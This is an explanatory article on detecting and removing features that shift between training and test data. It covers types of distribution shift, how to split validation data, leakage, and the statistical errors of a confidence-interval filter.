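# Finding and removing features that shift between training and test data

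## Why a model predicts badly when its data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model learns from and the data it is later applied to. It can arise when a hospital fits a model to last year's patients and applies it to this year's. Standard methods assume that both sets of cases come from the same population, and the model's accuracy can fall when they do not. A common response is to compare the two sets one input at a time and remove the inputs whose values have shifted. Whether this helps depends on how the shift reduces accuracy.

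### Basic terms

A feature is an input variable that a model uses to make predictions, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Training data are the examples from which the model learns, each with a label, the known outcome. Test data are the examples on which someone scores or uses the model, and their labels may be unknown. A loss measures how bad a single prediction is. For a numerical outcome, it is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the truth, whose average is the mean squared error. For a class label, it can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Fitting a model means choosing its parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted, to make the average loss on the training data small, but the user cares about the average loss on the test data.

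The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common score for models that separate two classes. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two sick patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones 0.6 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in three of the four sick–healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

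Comparing samples also requires the standard deviation, the standard error and the confidence interval, which people often confuse. The standard deviation measures how widely individual values scatter around their mean. The standard error measures how much the mean would vary across repeated samples, and so how precise it is (Habibzadeh, 2025, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*). The six values 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, an example from *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, have a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of values gives a standard error of about 0.5. In a reasonably large sample, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about two standard errors to either side, and 95% of intervals built this way contain the true mean. With 600 values of the same spread, the standard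 error drops to 0.05 and the interval runs from about 3.2 to 3.4, although the individual values still range from 2 to 5.

### Kinds of shift

Let X stand for the features and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how often different cases occur, and P(Y | X) describes how likely each outcome is for a case with given features. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift, its name for distribution shift, as any difference between the joint distributions of the training and test data. Since the joint distribution is the product of P(X) and P(Y | X), any such difference comes from a change in one or both of them.

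In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from recent smoking habits in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk that goes with a given habit.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common each outcome is, with no change in the distribution of features among cases with the same outcome. It is natural to describe this with the factorisation P(Y) × P(X | Y), because P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of diagnosis. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become rarer without changing its symptoms. Suppose 80% of people with an infection cough, and 10% of people without it. If 10% of patients have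 the infection, 47% of those who cough are infected. If only 1% have it, 7% are. A model trained during an epidemic would therefore greatly overestimate a coughing patient's risk of infection once the disease became rare. The share of patients who cough also falls, from 17% to about 11%, so the change in the outcome changes the distribution of the feature too.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). Americans in different regions use different words for a soft drink, so a model that learned one region's usage will get another's wrong. Dive into Deep Learning also describes an extreme version, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. Neither a comparison of features nor any other method that uses only the inputs can detect this swap, because P(X) has not changed.

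Measurement shift is a change in how a feature is measured while the underlying quantity stays the same. If a clinic switches its thermometers from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a model that treats readings above 38 as fever will flag every patient. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, describe the general case as a measuring process that turns a hidden description of each example into the observed X. The hidden description and its relation to the outcome stay the same, and only the measuring process differs, as when two hospitals use different scanners. Recovering the old features from the new readings is enough to correct such a shift, but not a concept shift, in which the old features no longer separate the classes as they did.

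Researchers do not all use these names in the same way. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one earlier paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y | X), the reverse of the usual meaning. Their own definition of concept shift, for problems where the features cause the outcome, requires P(X) to stay fixed. They set aside cases where both P(X) and P(Y | X) change, calling them rarer and currently impossible to solve. Their claim of rarity is doubtful, because Storkey suggests that the most common shift may be a change in the mix of sources that data come from, such as the factories that supply one retailer. If the sources differ both in their inputs and in how the outcome depends on them, a new mix changes P(X) and P(Y | X) together. It is therefore safer to call any change in P(Y | X) concept shift, whether or not P(X) also changes.

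### How covariate shift does harm

Concept shift hurts predictions because the model applies a rule that no longer holds. Under covariate shift the rule still holds, which makes the harm harder to explain. Storkey points out that a stranger's smoking habits do not affect one's own risk of cancer, so a correct prediction for a given X should not depend on how common that X is.

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) proves that, for models that predict probabilities, the true parameters give the lowest expected loss over any population of x. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. At each value of x, the expected loss under any other parameters is higher by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. The true parameters are therefore best at every x, so they are also best on average.

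Covariate shift leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, so it cannot move the best boundary between two classes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate it with an example in which they report that the boundary does move. Their two classes have a single feature that follows bell curves centred at −1.5 and 1.5 in training, and the second curve moves to 0.5 in the test data. If the second class really has moved, the probability of that class at x = −0.25 rises from about 18% to about 73% (with their variance of 0.5 and classes of equal size). This changes P(Y | X), so the example shows concept shift.

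Covariate shift changes the model's average loss by changing how often each kind of case occurs. The overall loss is the average of e(x), the model's expected loss on cases with features x, weighted by P(x). Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 2% of patients under 60 and on 20% of older ones. With nine younger patients to every older one, its error rate is 3.8%. With equal numbers it is 11%, although neither the model nor the disease has changed. A shift towards younger patients would lower the error rate, and many shifts do no harm. A shift does harm when it moves cases to regions where e(x) is large, which may be because the model is too simple or because the training data had few or no examples there.

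### A model too simple for the truth

Suppose y = x² exactly, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits a straight line. The best slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the means, 1/2 for x and 1/3 for y, so its equation is y = x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056, so it appears to fit the training data very well.

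Now suppose the test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. At x = 2, the line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. The mean squared error over the new range is the average of (x² − x + 1/6)², which is 241/180, or about 1.34. This is 241 times the training error. P(Y | X) has not changed, because y = x² in both ranges. A model with a squared term would have recovered y = x² exactly from the training data and had no error on the test data.

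A model is misspecified when no choice of its parameters can reproduce the truth, as with the line here. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that whether ordinary fitting is good enough depends on this property. A misspecified model has no parameters that are best everywhere, so ordinary fitting finds the best compromise for the training inputs, which may be poor for the test inputs. In large samples, the best correction is to weight each training example by the ratio of its test density to its training density. If the model is correct, unweighted fitting is optimal. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between full weighting and none, because strong weights make the fit noisier.

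Weighting helps when the training inputs run from 0 to 2 and the test inputs from 1 to 2. The best line over the whole training range is 2x − 2/3, with a test error of 0.089. The density ratio is zero below 1, so the weighted fit ignores that half of the data and gives 3x − 13/6, with an error of 0.0056, sixteen times smaller. Weighting could not have helped in the original example because there were no training points beyond 1. Storkey regards gains of this kind only as a saving in computation, because the weights turn the line into a local model, and a richer model fitted to all the data would bring the same improvement.

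Researchers disagree about how much this matters for large modern models. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, argue that such models are expressive enough to count as approximately correct. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, agree that extra capacity helps, because it brings the model closer to the truth. But they also extend Shimodaira's result to kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the sample grows, the fit approaches the best approximation the model allows, which depends on the weights unless the model can express the truth exactly. Even a flexible model may be unable to do so, for instance if it allows only smooth curves and the truth has a jump. With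 a linear or logistic model on a table of features, it is safer to assume misspecification.

### Too few examples, or none

A correct model can still predict badly if it saw few training examples where the test cases now lie. Ge and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of correct models, the extra test loss from ordinary fitting is at most of the order of

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

up to logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of training examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and test inputs, which express how precisely each kind of data would pin down the parameters. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

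For least-squares fitting, the extra mean squared error is roughly the noise variance times the trace, divided by n. The squared-term model from the example has three parameters, so its trace is 3 when there is no shift. When training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and test inputs between 1 and 2, the trace is 255. With 100 training examples and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this shift raises the extra error from 0.0003 to about 0.026. That is about a fiftieth of the line's 1.34, and it shrinks with more training data, whereas more data of the same kind would not fix the line's error. If only 5% of the training inputs fall between 1 and 2, the trace drops from 255 to about 20.

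If the true relationship were a straight line and the analyst fitted one, the same change of range would raise the trace only from 2 to 14. The extra terms in a more flexible model protect against misspecification, but they also make predictions less certain where examples are scarce.

All these figures depend on the curve keeping its form beyond the training range, which the training data cannot confirm. Suppose the true curve is x² up to x = 1 and then continues smoothly as the straight line 2x − 1. The training examples, which lie between 0 and 1, would be the same, but the squared-term model would have a mean squared error of 0.2 between 1 and 2. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the picture, because the training set contained none.

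When the training and test inputs don't overlap, it is hard to test whether a shift is covariate or concept shift, because there is no x at which to compare the outcomes in both samples. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) instead uses optimal transport to match training inputs to test inputs, then compares the outcome distributions within each matched pair.

### The decision about features

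In real data sets, these problems affect many features at once. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company used university students as its healthy group because blood from healthy older men was hard to get. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, but by age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption and physical activity as much as by the disease. Among real patients, healthy and sick men would not differ in those ways. Deleting the age column would have left the other differences in the data.

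Deleting a feature can also increase the test error. In the x² example, the only feature has shifted completely, so any sensible filter would flag it. Without x, the best constant prediction from the training data is the mean, 1/3, and the test error rises from 1.34 to 4.76.

Covariate shift can be a reason to keep more features. In *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026) consider a manufacturer that must choose a device's sensors before knowing where customers will use the device. Each customer refits a sparse linear model, which gives most features a coefficient of zero, and the features the model needs can change with the input distribution. The paper's method removes a sensor only if it would go unused under every shift within a stated range.

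The person building the model usually has to choose which features to keep using only a list of the features, a labelled training sample and a test sample that may have no labels.

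## Choosing which samples to compare

Whether a feature has shifted depends on which two samples an analyst compares. Patients' ages may match between two random halves of one hospital's records but differ between that hospital and another. The real test data may have no labels, or may not exist yet, so the analyst usually holds back part of the labelled data to stand in for them. The held-back cases should differ from the rest in the same way that the model's future cases will differ from its training data.

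### Random, temporal and grouped splits

A random split chooses test rows by chance. A temporal split uses the latest rows for testing, so every test case comes after every training case. A grouped split keeps all rows from each source, such as a hospital or a customer, together in either the training set or the test set, so the model is tested only on sources that are absent from its training data.

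The right split depends on the purpose as well as the data. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two analysts, Alice and Bob, who have the same table of transactions. Alice audits past transactions for fraud. Her labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same historical pool, so a random split suits her, and a temporal split would make her model look worse than it is. Bob wants to stop new fraud as it happens, so he needs a temporal split, and a random one would overstate his model's accuracy. If Alice's labelled transactions are a random sample of the pool, any feature that a shift filter flags in her data is a false alarm.

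How much a random split overstates a model's performance varies a good deal. On the flight-delay data of *Aeolus* (2025), the AUC of seven models was on average 0.057 higher with a random split than with a temporal one. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks on advertisements, the gain was about 0.014 when the test period began on one date and less than 0.001 in either direction when it began on another. An analyst therefore can't correct the score from a random split by subtracting a standard amount. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) recommends checking a table for drift over time before splitting it at random, or at least keeping the latest rows as the test set.

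Splitting data by date can leave records from the same group in both the training and test sets. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, split several data sets at a date and found that 95% of hard drives and 75% of loans had records on both sides. On the same test rows, AUC was 0.041 higher after training on other records of the same drives than after training on records of different drives. This gain is real if the model will monitor drives already in the training data, but a score that includes it is misleading for new drives.

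The wrong split can also make a feature look better than it is. Hendel predicted sepsis in intensive care and compared raw measurements with data in which each gap was filled with the patient's last known value. Because the filled-in values made patients easier to recognise, filling the gaps seemed to add 0.163 to the AUC when a random split put hours from the same patient in both the training and test data. It added 0.046 when whole patients were held out.

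The time between samples also matters. Hendel trained a classifier to tell which of two records from the same drive came first. Its AUC was 0.525 for records a month apart, little better than guessing, but 0.734 for records three to six months apart. A filter tested on next month's data would therefore miss much of the shift that affects a model used for half a year.

### What BeyondArena found

*Beyond IID* introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark for models that predict from tables. Its curators chose 142 data sets by hand from 1,128 and gave each the split that suits its original purpose: random for 103, temporal for 21 and grouped for 18. They compared 11 models. Eight were conventional, including linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks. The other three were tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many other tables and use a new table's labelled rows as context, without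 further training.

The foundation models did best on data with random splits, but RealMLP, a neural network that the researchers tuned for each data set, ranked first on both temporal and grouped data. Data set size explains most of the temporal result. More than half of the temporal data sets (57%) had over 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and foundation models do badly on large tables. With size and other properties accounted for, a temporal split lowered the best foundation model by only 0.2 places in a ranking of 28, which is indistinguishable from zero, while a grouped split lowered it by 5.9 places. The full order of models on grouped data remains uncertain, because only 18 of 351 pairs differed significantly.

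The researchers also tried random splits on two of the grouped data sets. Almost every model's error fell to zero in one of them, and the ranking of the models changed in both. The correlation between the rankings under the random and proper splits, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings), was 0.60 in one data set and 0.49 in the other. So a random split of grouped data can lead an analyst to choose the wrong model and to overestimate how well it will perform.

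### Where to take the validation data

Validation data are labelled cases that an analyst keeps out of fitting and uses to make choices, such as when to stop training or which features to keep. With temporal data, analysts usually fit on the older rows and validate on the newest. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, tested this practice on the eight data sets of TabReD, a benchmark of tables with dates. They kept the test period fixed and changed only how they divided the earlier data between training and validation.

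Dividing the earlier data at random improved test results by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods, a figure that combines increases in AUC with reductions in root mean squared error. But it also made results less stable, raising their standard deviation by 154% on average. Cai and Ye's own split reverses the usual order by training on the newest rows and validating on the oldest. It improved test results by 2.18% and raised the standard deviation by only 17%.

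They then used three of the methods to separate two causes. Training on rows right up to the test period, with the same validation data, gained 1.62%. Keeping the training data the same but moving the validation data further from it, to better match the gap between training and test, gained another 0.59%.

Cai and Ye's detailed results show that almost all of the 1.62% average gain comes from two of the eight data sets. About three quarters comes from one on house prices, and nearly all the rest from one on shop offers. In both, the rows are spread very unevenly over time. The average gain on the other six was about 0.03%. Training on the newest rows is a sensible default, but these results don't show that it usually makes much difference.

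BeyondArena found that, for temporal and grouped data, validation splits of the matching kind gave better test results than random splits. The improvement was clear for linear models and LightGBM, a tree ensemble, but there was hardly any for a second kind of tree ensemble. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, despite seeming to point the other way, because BeyondArena's temporal validation cuts the training period into intervals, holds out each in turn and averages the resulting models, so most of those models were trained on the newest rows.

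A random validation split also mixes early and late rows, so a shift filter will miss even a feature that drifts strongly. The analyst can avoid this by screening features on a later period, then refitting the chosen model on all the data up to the test period.

### Leakage through the filter

Leakage happens when information that would be unavailable in real use affects a model or its score. A shift filter risks leakage because it uses the test data by design. The harm depends on whether the filter uses only the inputs or also the labels.

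*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that processing held-out inputs can distort the score in either direction even if the labels stay hidden, though many statisticians have thought this safe. In one example, a feature has many equally common categories, each with its own fixed outcome. An analyst merges every category that appears fewer than twice into a "rare" group, for which the model predicts the overall average. Suppose there are 20 categories, 20 training cases and one held-out case, and the outcomes vary between categories with a variance of 1. If the analyst counts the held-out case when deciding which categories are rare, the expected squared error on that case is 0.36. On a new case it is 0.72, because the new case was not counted towards its own category's total. With 100 training cases, the errors fall to 0.006 and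 0.036.

In another of their examples, the score is too pessimistic. An analyst keeps the features that vary most across the training and held-out rows combined. These features tend to have unusually extreme values in the held-out rows, so the errors there are larger than on new data. The bias usually shrinks as the sample grows, but it can be very large when a small sample has many features.

A shift filter creates the same kind of dependence, because it keeps the features on which one test set resembles the training data, and part of that resemblance is luck. This is acceptable if the model only has to predict for that test set. For example, a bank that must assess all of this month's loan applications has every applicant's inputs before it decides, so it can use them to screen features. The evaluation score then measures performance on this month's batch. To estimate how the model would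 do next month, the bank needs a batch it didn't use for screening. If it plans to rerun the filter every month, it should also rerun it during the evaluation, so that the score measures the performance of the whole procedure.

Choosing features by their effect on the test labels is worse, because it favours whatever happened to work on those cases. Suppose an analyst tries 20 sets of features, each giving a model that is right 80% of the time, and scores them on 400 labelled test cases. The standard error of each score is 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83.7% on average, although it is no better than the others. Real feature sets overlap, which reduces the exaggeration, but the best score is still biased upward.

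Moscovich and Rosset avoid this problem by treating every such step as part of the learning method. The analyst works out the step from the training data alone, fits the model, and then applies both to the held-out cases.

### Three periods

For temporal data, a safe approach is to divide the labelled rows into three consecutive periods. The analyst fits models on the first, uses the second to screen features and tune settings, and leaves the third untouched until every choice is final. Grouped data can be divided the same way, with different hospitals or customers in each of the three sets.

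*Time Aggregation Features for XGBoost Models* (Pinchuk, 2025) used this arrangement twice on a sample of about four million advertisements shown over ten days in October 2014. The percentages are the share of advertisements that people clicked.

| | Training | Screening and tuning | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 21–28 October (17.15%) | 29 October (15.70%) | 30 October (16.91%) |
| Second run | 21–27 October (17.52%) | 28 October (15.25%) | 29 October (15.70%) |

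A short screening period can be misleading. In the first run, the click rate fell by about 1.5 percentage points on the screening day, then recovered most of that drop on the test day. A filter that reacts to a one-day change in a feature could likewise remove the feature just before it recovers. Repeating the procedure with earlier dates helps expose such accidents, but the runs may then share days. Here, 29 October is the screening day in one run and the test day in the other, so an analyst who picked features by their results on that day in the first run could not treat it as unseen in the second. The safest course is to reserve a final period that none of the runs use.

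Features that summarise the past need the same care. Pinchuk calculated the features for each hour only from earlier hours, and assumed that clicks become known within an hour. Other outcomes take longer to become known. For example, if a loan counts as bad only after a year without payment, loans made last month have no final label yet, so the analyst must leave a year between the training loans and the date of prediction.

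If the real test data have no labels, all three periods must come from the labelled data. The analyst uses these periods to choose the filter's rule, including its threshold, and then applies the same rule to the real test inputs.

### Dates, row numbers and identifiers

Some columns look shifted because of the split itself. After a temporal split, every date in the test data is later than every date in the training data. The same is true of row numbers if the rows are stored in date order, and after a split grouped by customer, no customer number appears in both sets. Any measure of shift will give these columns its highest score, and a classifier trained to separate training rows from test rows (adversarial validation) could succeed using the date alone, without showing whether the other features shifted. These columns should therefore be removed before the comparison. BeyondArena's curators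 dropped row identifiers that carried no information, and shuffled the rows of data sets without a temporal split in case their order gave away the outcome.

Other columns indicate time less obviously. In Hendel's mortgage data, a classifier could tell which of two records of the same loan was earlier with an AUC of 0.834. Removing the loan's balance, age and remaining term lowered this to 0.549. But these columns also helped predict which loans would go bad. Removing them lowered the AUC for that task from 0.886 to 0.766 on loans absent from training. These test loans came from the same years as the training loans, so the comparison does not show how useful the columns would be in later years, but it is a reason not to delete them automatically.

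A date can also contain useful repeating information, such as the day of the week. In Cai and Ye's experiments, adding the raw date as a number made results 0.05% worse on average, and splitting it into year, month, day and smaller units made them 0.39% worse. An encoding built from yearly, monthly, weekly and daily cycles improved them by 0.54%. Cycles can also distort a filter's results. If the test data come from December, outdoor temperature will look shifted compared with a whole year of training data, but perhaps not compared with the previous December.

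### Features that drift during training

Many features that differ between training and test data were already changing during the training period. In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, Cai and Ye (2025) found features in the TabReD data whose mean, spread or skewness changed over time. They point out that such changes can alter what a value means, as when a salary that was once high becomes ordinary because wages have risen.

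Drift within the training period is easier to judge than a shift that appears only in the test data, because the training data has labels throughout. The analyst can fit one model with the feature and one without it on the early months, then compare their errors on the later months. If the feature's distribution changed between the two periods and the model that used it still did better, the drift is a poor reason to drop it. Repeating the comparison with several split dates shows whether the result holds. The same method works for groups. If a blood test's values differ as much among the training hospitals as between them and a new one, the analyst can hold out each training hospital in turn and see whether the test still helps.

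Splits of the labelled data are reliable evidence only to the extent that future drift resembles past drift. They cannot show the effect of a shift that begins after the labels end, such as when a hospital changes its record system on the first day of the test period.

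## The confidence-interval filter and its arithmetic

The confidence-interval filter is a simple way to look for shifted features. The analyst calculates each feature's training mean, the 95% confidence interval for that mean, and the test mean, then drops the feature if the test mean falls outside the interval.

Suppose 10,000 training patients have a mean age of 60, with a standard deviation of 15 years. The standard error is 15/√10,000, or 0.15 years, so the interval runs from 59.7 to 60.3. If 1,000 test patients have a mean age of 60.5, the filter drops age. But the test mean has its own standard error of 0.47 years, so a half-year difference is unremarkable even if both samples come from the same population.

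No published study appears to have tested this filter, though related methods are in use. *Three-Class Emotion Classification for Audiovisual Scenes Based on Ensemble Learning Scheme* (2025) used manual review to drop features whose training and test distributions barely overlapped. Feature-engine, a Python library, can automatically drop features whose population stability index (PSI), a measure of how far a distribution has moved, exceeds a threshold. Statisticians have studied the filter's central calculation in another setting, where they asked how often a repeated experiment gives a mean inside the original experiment's confidence interval. For an unshifted feature, the test set is such a repeat of the training sample, usually with fewer rows.

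### Three intervals that look alike

For a feature that follows a bell curve, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations covers 95% of individual values. In the example, this range runs from about 31 to 89 years. Unlike the confidence interval for the mean, it does not narrow with more rows.

Confusing the interval for the mean with the range for single values causes opposite errors. An analyst who checks individual test patients against the interval for the mean, 59.7 to 60.3, will find about 98% of them outside it, whether or not age has shifted. An analyst who checks the test mean against the range for single values will keep age in the model until the average test patient is nearly 90. The mean-shift filter in dupin, another Python library, also uses the scale of single values. It divides the difference between two means by a standard deviation and converts the result into the probability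 that a single value would lie that far from its mean. A shift of one standard deviation has a probability of 32%, although in samples of 10,000 and 1,000 it is 30 times the standard error of the difference.

Confidence intervals can also describe a feature's relation to the outcome, such as its coefficient in a regression. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) used confidence intervals for logistic regression coefficients to look for changes between adjacent years. This method tests for concept shift and needs outcome labels from both periods. It is also harder to set up, because a regression cannot separate the effects of features that rise and fall together. The researchers kept the 100 features most strongly associated with the outcome in each year, then removed rare features and one of each nearly duplicate pair. A feature can pass the check on means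 and fail this one, or the reverse. For example, patients' average age may stay at 60 while a new vaccine weakens the link between age and disease.

### How often an unshifted feature passes

Suppose a feature has the same mean and the same standard deviation σ in both populations. The training mean has a variance of σ²/n_train and the test mean a variance of σ²/n_test. If the samples are independent, these variances add, so the standard error of the difference between the means is σ√(1/n_train + 1/n_test). The filter allows a difference of only 1.96σ/√n_train, which leaves out the test sample's share of the error. Dividing the allowed difference by the true standard error gives the chance that the feature passes:

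P(pass) = 2Φ(1.96 / √(1 + n_train/n_test)) − 1

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the test set were infinitely large, the square root would be 1 and the chance would be 95%. When the training and test sets are the same size, the chance is 83.4%.

This chance is called the capture percentage. *The difference between a confidence interval and a capture percentage* (Lakens, 2016) credits the 83.4% figure to Cumming and Maillardet (2006). *Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) explains that the 95% is how often intervals contain the true mean, which is fixed, whereas a second sample mean varies too. Differences between successive means are therefore √2 times as spread out as the means. In an online study, Cumming and two colleagues asked authors from leading journals in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to mark where repeated means would plausibly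 fall. Most seemed to believe, incorrectly, that a 95% interval captures about 95% of them.

In *Prediction Interval*, Spence and Stanley (2016) used simulation to measure the capture percentage for unequal samples. They drew a sample from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, calculated its 95% confidence interval, then drew a second sample and checked whether its mean fell inside that interval. They did this 50,000 times for each pair of sample sizes. Their results closely match the formula.

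| Training rows per test row | Pass rate, formula | Pass rate, simulation | Features dropped out of 200 unshifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.8% | 93.8–93.9% | 12 |
| 1 | 83.4% | 83.5–84.3% | 33 |
| 4 | 61.9% | 62.1% | 76 |
| 10 | 44.5% | 44.6–45.0% | 111 |
| 20 | 33.1% | 32.9% | 134 |

With the common split of 80% for training and 20% for testing, a ratio of 4, the filter drops 38% of features that have not shifted. More training data makes this worse, because it narrows the interval but leaves the test mean just as noisy. An analyst who has to use a single interval should put it around the smaller sample. With ten training rows for every test row, the test set's interval contains the training mean of an unshifted feature 93.8% of the time.

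These are averages over many training samples, and individual intervals differ a lot. For equal samples, Cumming gives a median capture percentage of 89.6%, above the mean of 83.4%, because a few badly placed intervals pull the mean down. The 5% of intervals that miss the true mean capture fewer than half of later means. If an analyst checks each month's data against the same training intervals, the features with badly placed intervals will keep failing, which will look like confirmation of a shift. At a ratio of 10, even an interval centred exactly on the true mean would capture only 46% of test means.

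The same mistake affects other statistics. For correlations, Spence and Stanley found capture percentages of 83–84% with equal samples and about 44% at a ratio of 10, so an analyst who compares a feature's correlation with the outcome in this way will also see many false changes. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives an example for the PSI of a feature with five categories. Treating the reference sample as exact, when it is an estimate from as many rows as the new sample, raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31.5%.

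### Two hundred features that have not shifted

Suppose a table has 200 features, none of which has shifted, with 10,000 training rows and 1,000 test rows. The filter drops 111 of the features (55.5%) on average. A test that uses the correct standard error would drop 10 on average, because each feature has a 5% chance of a false alarm. These averages hold even if the features are correlated, although the number dropped then varies more from one test set to another.

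The remaining ten false alarms come from multiple testing. A test's p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had shifted, and with enough features some p-values will be small by luck. *Machine learning-based prediction of carotid intima–media thickness progression*, a study of thickening artery walls, compared nine features between its training and test sets. Only age differed significantly, with a p-value of 0.0183. The study took the model's AUC of over 0.7 on the test set as a sign that the model could withstand a shift in age. But if nothing had shifted and the nine tests were independent, the smallest p-value would still be 0.0183 or lower about 15% of the time, so age may not have shifted at all.

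The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For nine features the threshold becomes 0.05/9, or 0.0056, which age would not have met. For 200 features it is 0.00025, and the test mean must differ from the training mean by 3.66 standard errors, instead of 1.96, for a feature to be flagged. The chance of any false alarm among the 200 is then at most 5%. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compares methods for detecting shift, uses this correction because it holds however the tests depend on one another.

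The correction reduces sensitivity, as the table below shows for the same sample sizes. The last column gives the chance of detecting a feature whose true mean has moved by 0.1 standard deviations.

| Rule | Largest difference allowed (standard deviations) | Features dropped out of 200 unshifted | Chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test mean inside training interval, 95% | 0.020 | 111 | 99% |
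| The same interval, widened by Bonferroni | 0.037 | 54 | 97% |
| The two 95% intervals overlap | 0.082 | 2.8 | 71% |
| Two-sample test at 5% | 0.065 | 10 | 85% |
| Two-sample test with Bonferroni | 0.122 | 0.05 | 26% |

The original filter detects nearly every real shift only because it drops more than half of all features. Widening its interval to allow for 200 tests still leaves 54 false alarms, because the interval doesn't include the test sample's sampling error.

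In *Confidence Intervals and Replication*, Gordon accepts the 83.4% figure but objects to comparing a point with an interval, and proposes measuring how much of the second interval lies inside the first. Another way to compare the intervals is to check whether they overlap. This rule is stricter than a 5% test, and its false alarm rate depends on the sample sizes. When both samples come from the same population, their 95% intervals fail to overlap only 0.56% of the time if the samples are the same size, and 1.4% of the time if one is ten times as large as the other. A two-sample test is a better filter because the analyst can set the false alarm rate directly.

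### Large samples and trivial shifts

A correct test can still flag shifts that are too small to matter. With a million rows in each sample, the standard error of the difference is 0.0014 standard deviations. A shift of 0.01 standard deviations is then seven standard errors, which is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 200 features. For the patients' ages, that shift would change the mean by less than two months. If age follows a bell curve, the old and new distributions overlap by 99.6%.

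*Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (2025) calls this the vanishing p-value problem. The test correctly detects that the mean has changed, but the p-value depends on both the size of the change and the amount of data, so it cannot show the size alone. To measure the size, the analyst needs an effect size, such as the difference between the means in standard deviations, which does not grow with the number of rows. The paper's conclusion that the problem makes hypothesis testing worthless for many applications with big data is therefore too strong.

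### Changes that leave the mean alone

A filter that compares means can also miss large changes. Suppose a laboratory stops reporting a blood test, and the software fills every gap with the training mean. The feature's mean in the test data then equals its training mean, so the feature passes, although it no longer carries information about the patients. A feature can also pass if its values split into two distant groups, half above the old mean and half below. Comparing standard deviations would reveal both changes. Comparisons of whole distributions, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, can also detect changes in shape.

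Tests that check one feature at a time cannot detect a change in how features relate to each other. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan et al., 2026) describes such tests as "strictly blind to changes in correlation structure". Suppose two features each keep a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 while their correlation changes from 0.9 to −0.9. Each feature on its own looks the same as before, but the variance of the difference between them rises from 0.2 to 3.8. A model that relies on this difference will therefore receive many values far outside its training range.

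### Dependent rows and rare categories

The standard errors so far assume that the rows are independent. Many tables break this assumption because they hold several rows for each patient, customer or machine. In *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024) likewise warn that their calculations assume random sampling and cover no other source of error.

Suppose the 10,000 training rows are 100 hourly readings from each of 100 patients, and the 1,000 test rows are 100 readings from each of 10 other patients. If 20% of a feature's variance lies between patients, the variance of each mean is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 times what the row count implies, so the true standard errors are about 4.6 times as large. A two-sample test that treats the rows as independent would flag about 67% of unshifted features, and 42% even after a Bonferroni correction for 200 features.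 The analyst should average each patient's readings and compare the 100 training patients with the 10 test patients, using a t-test because there are so few patients.

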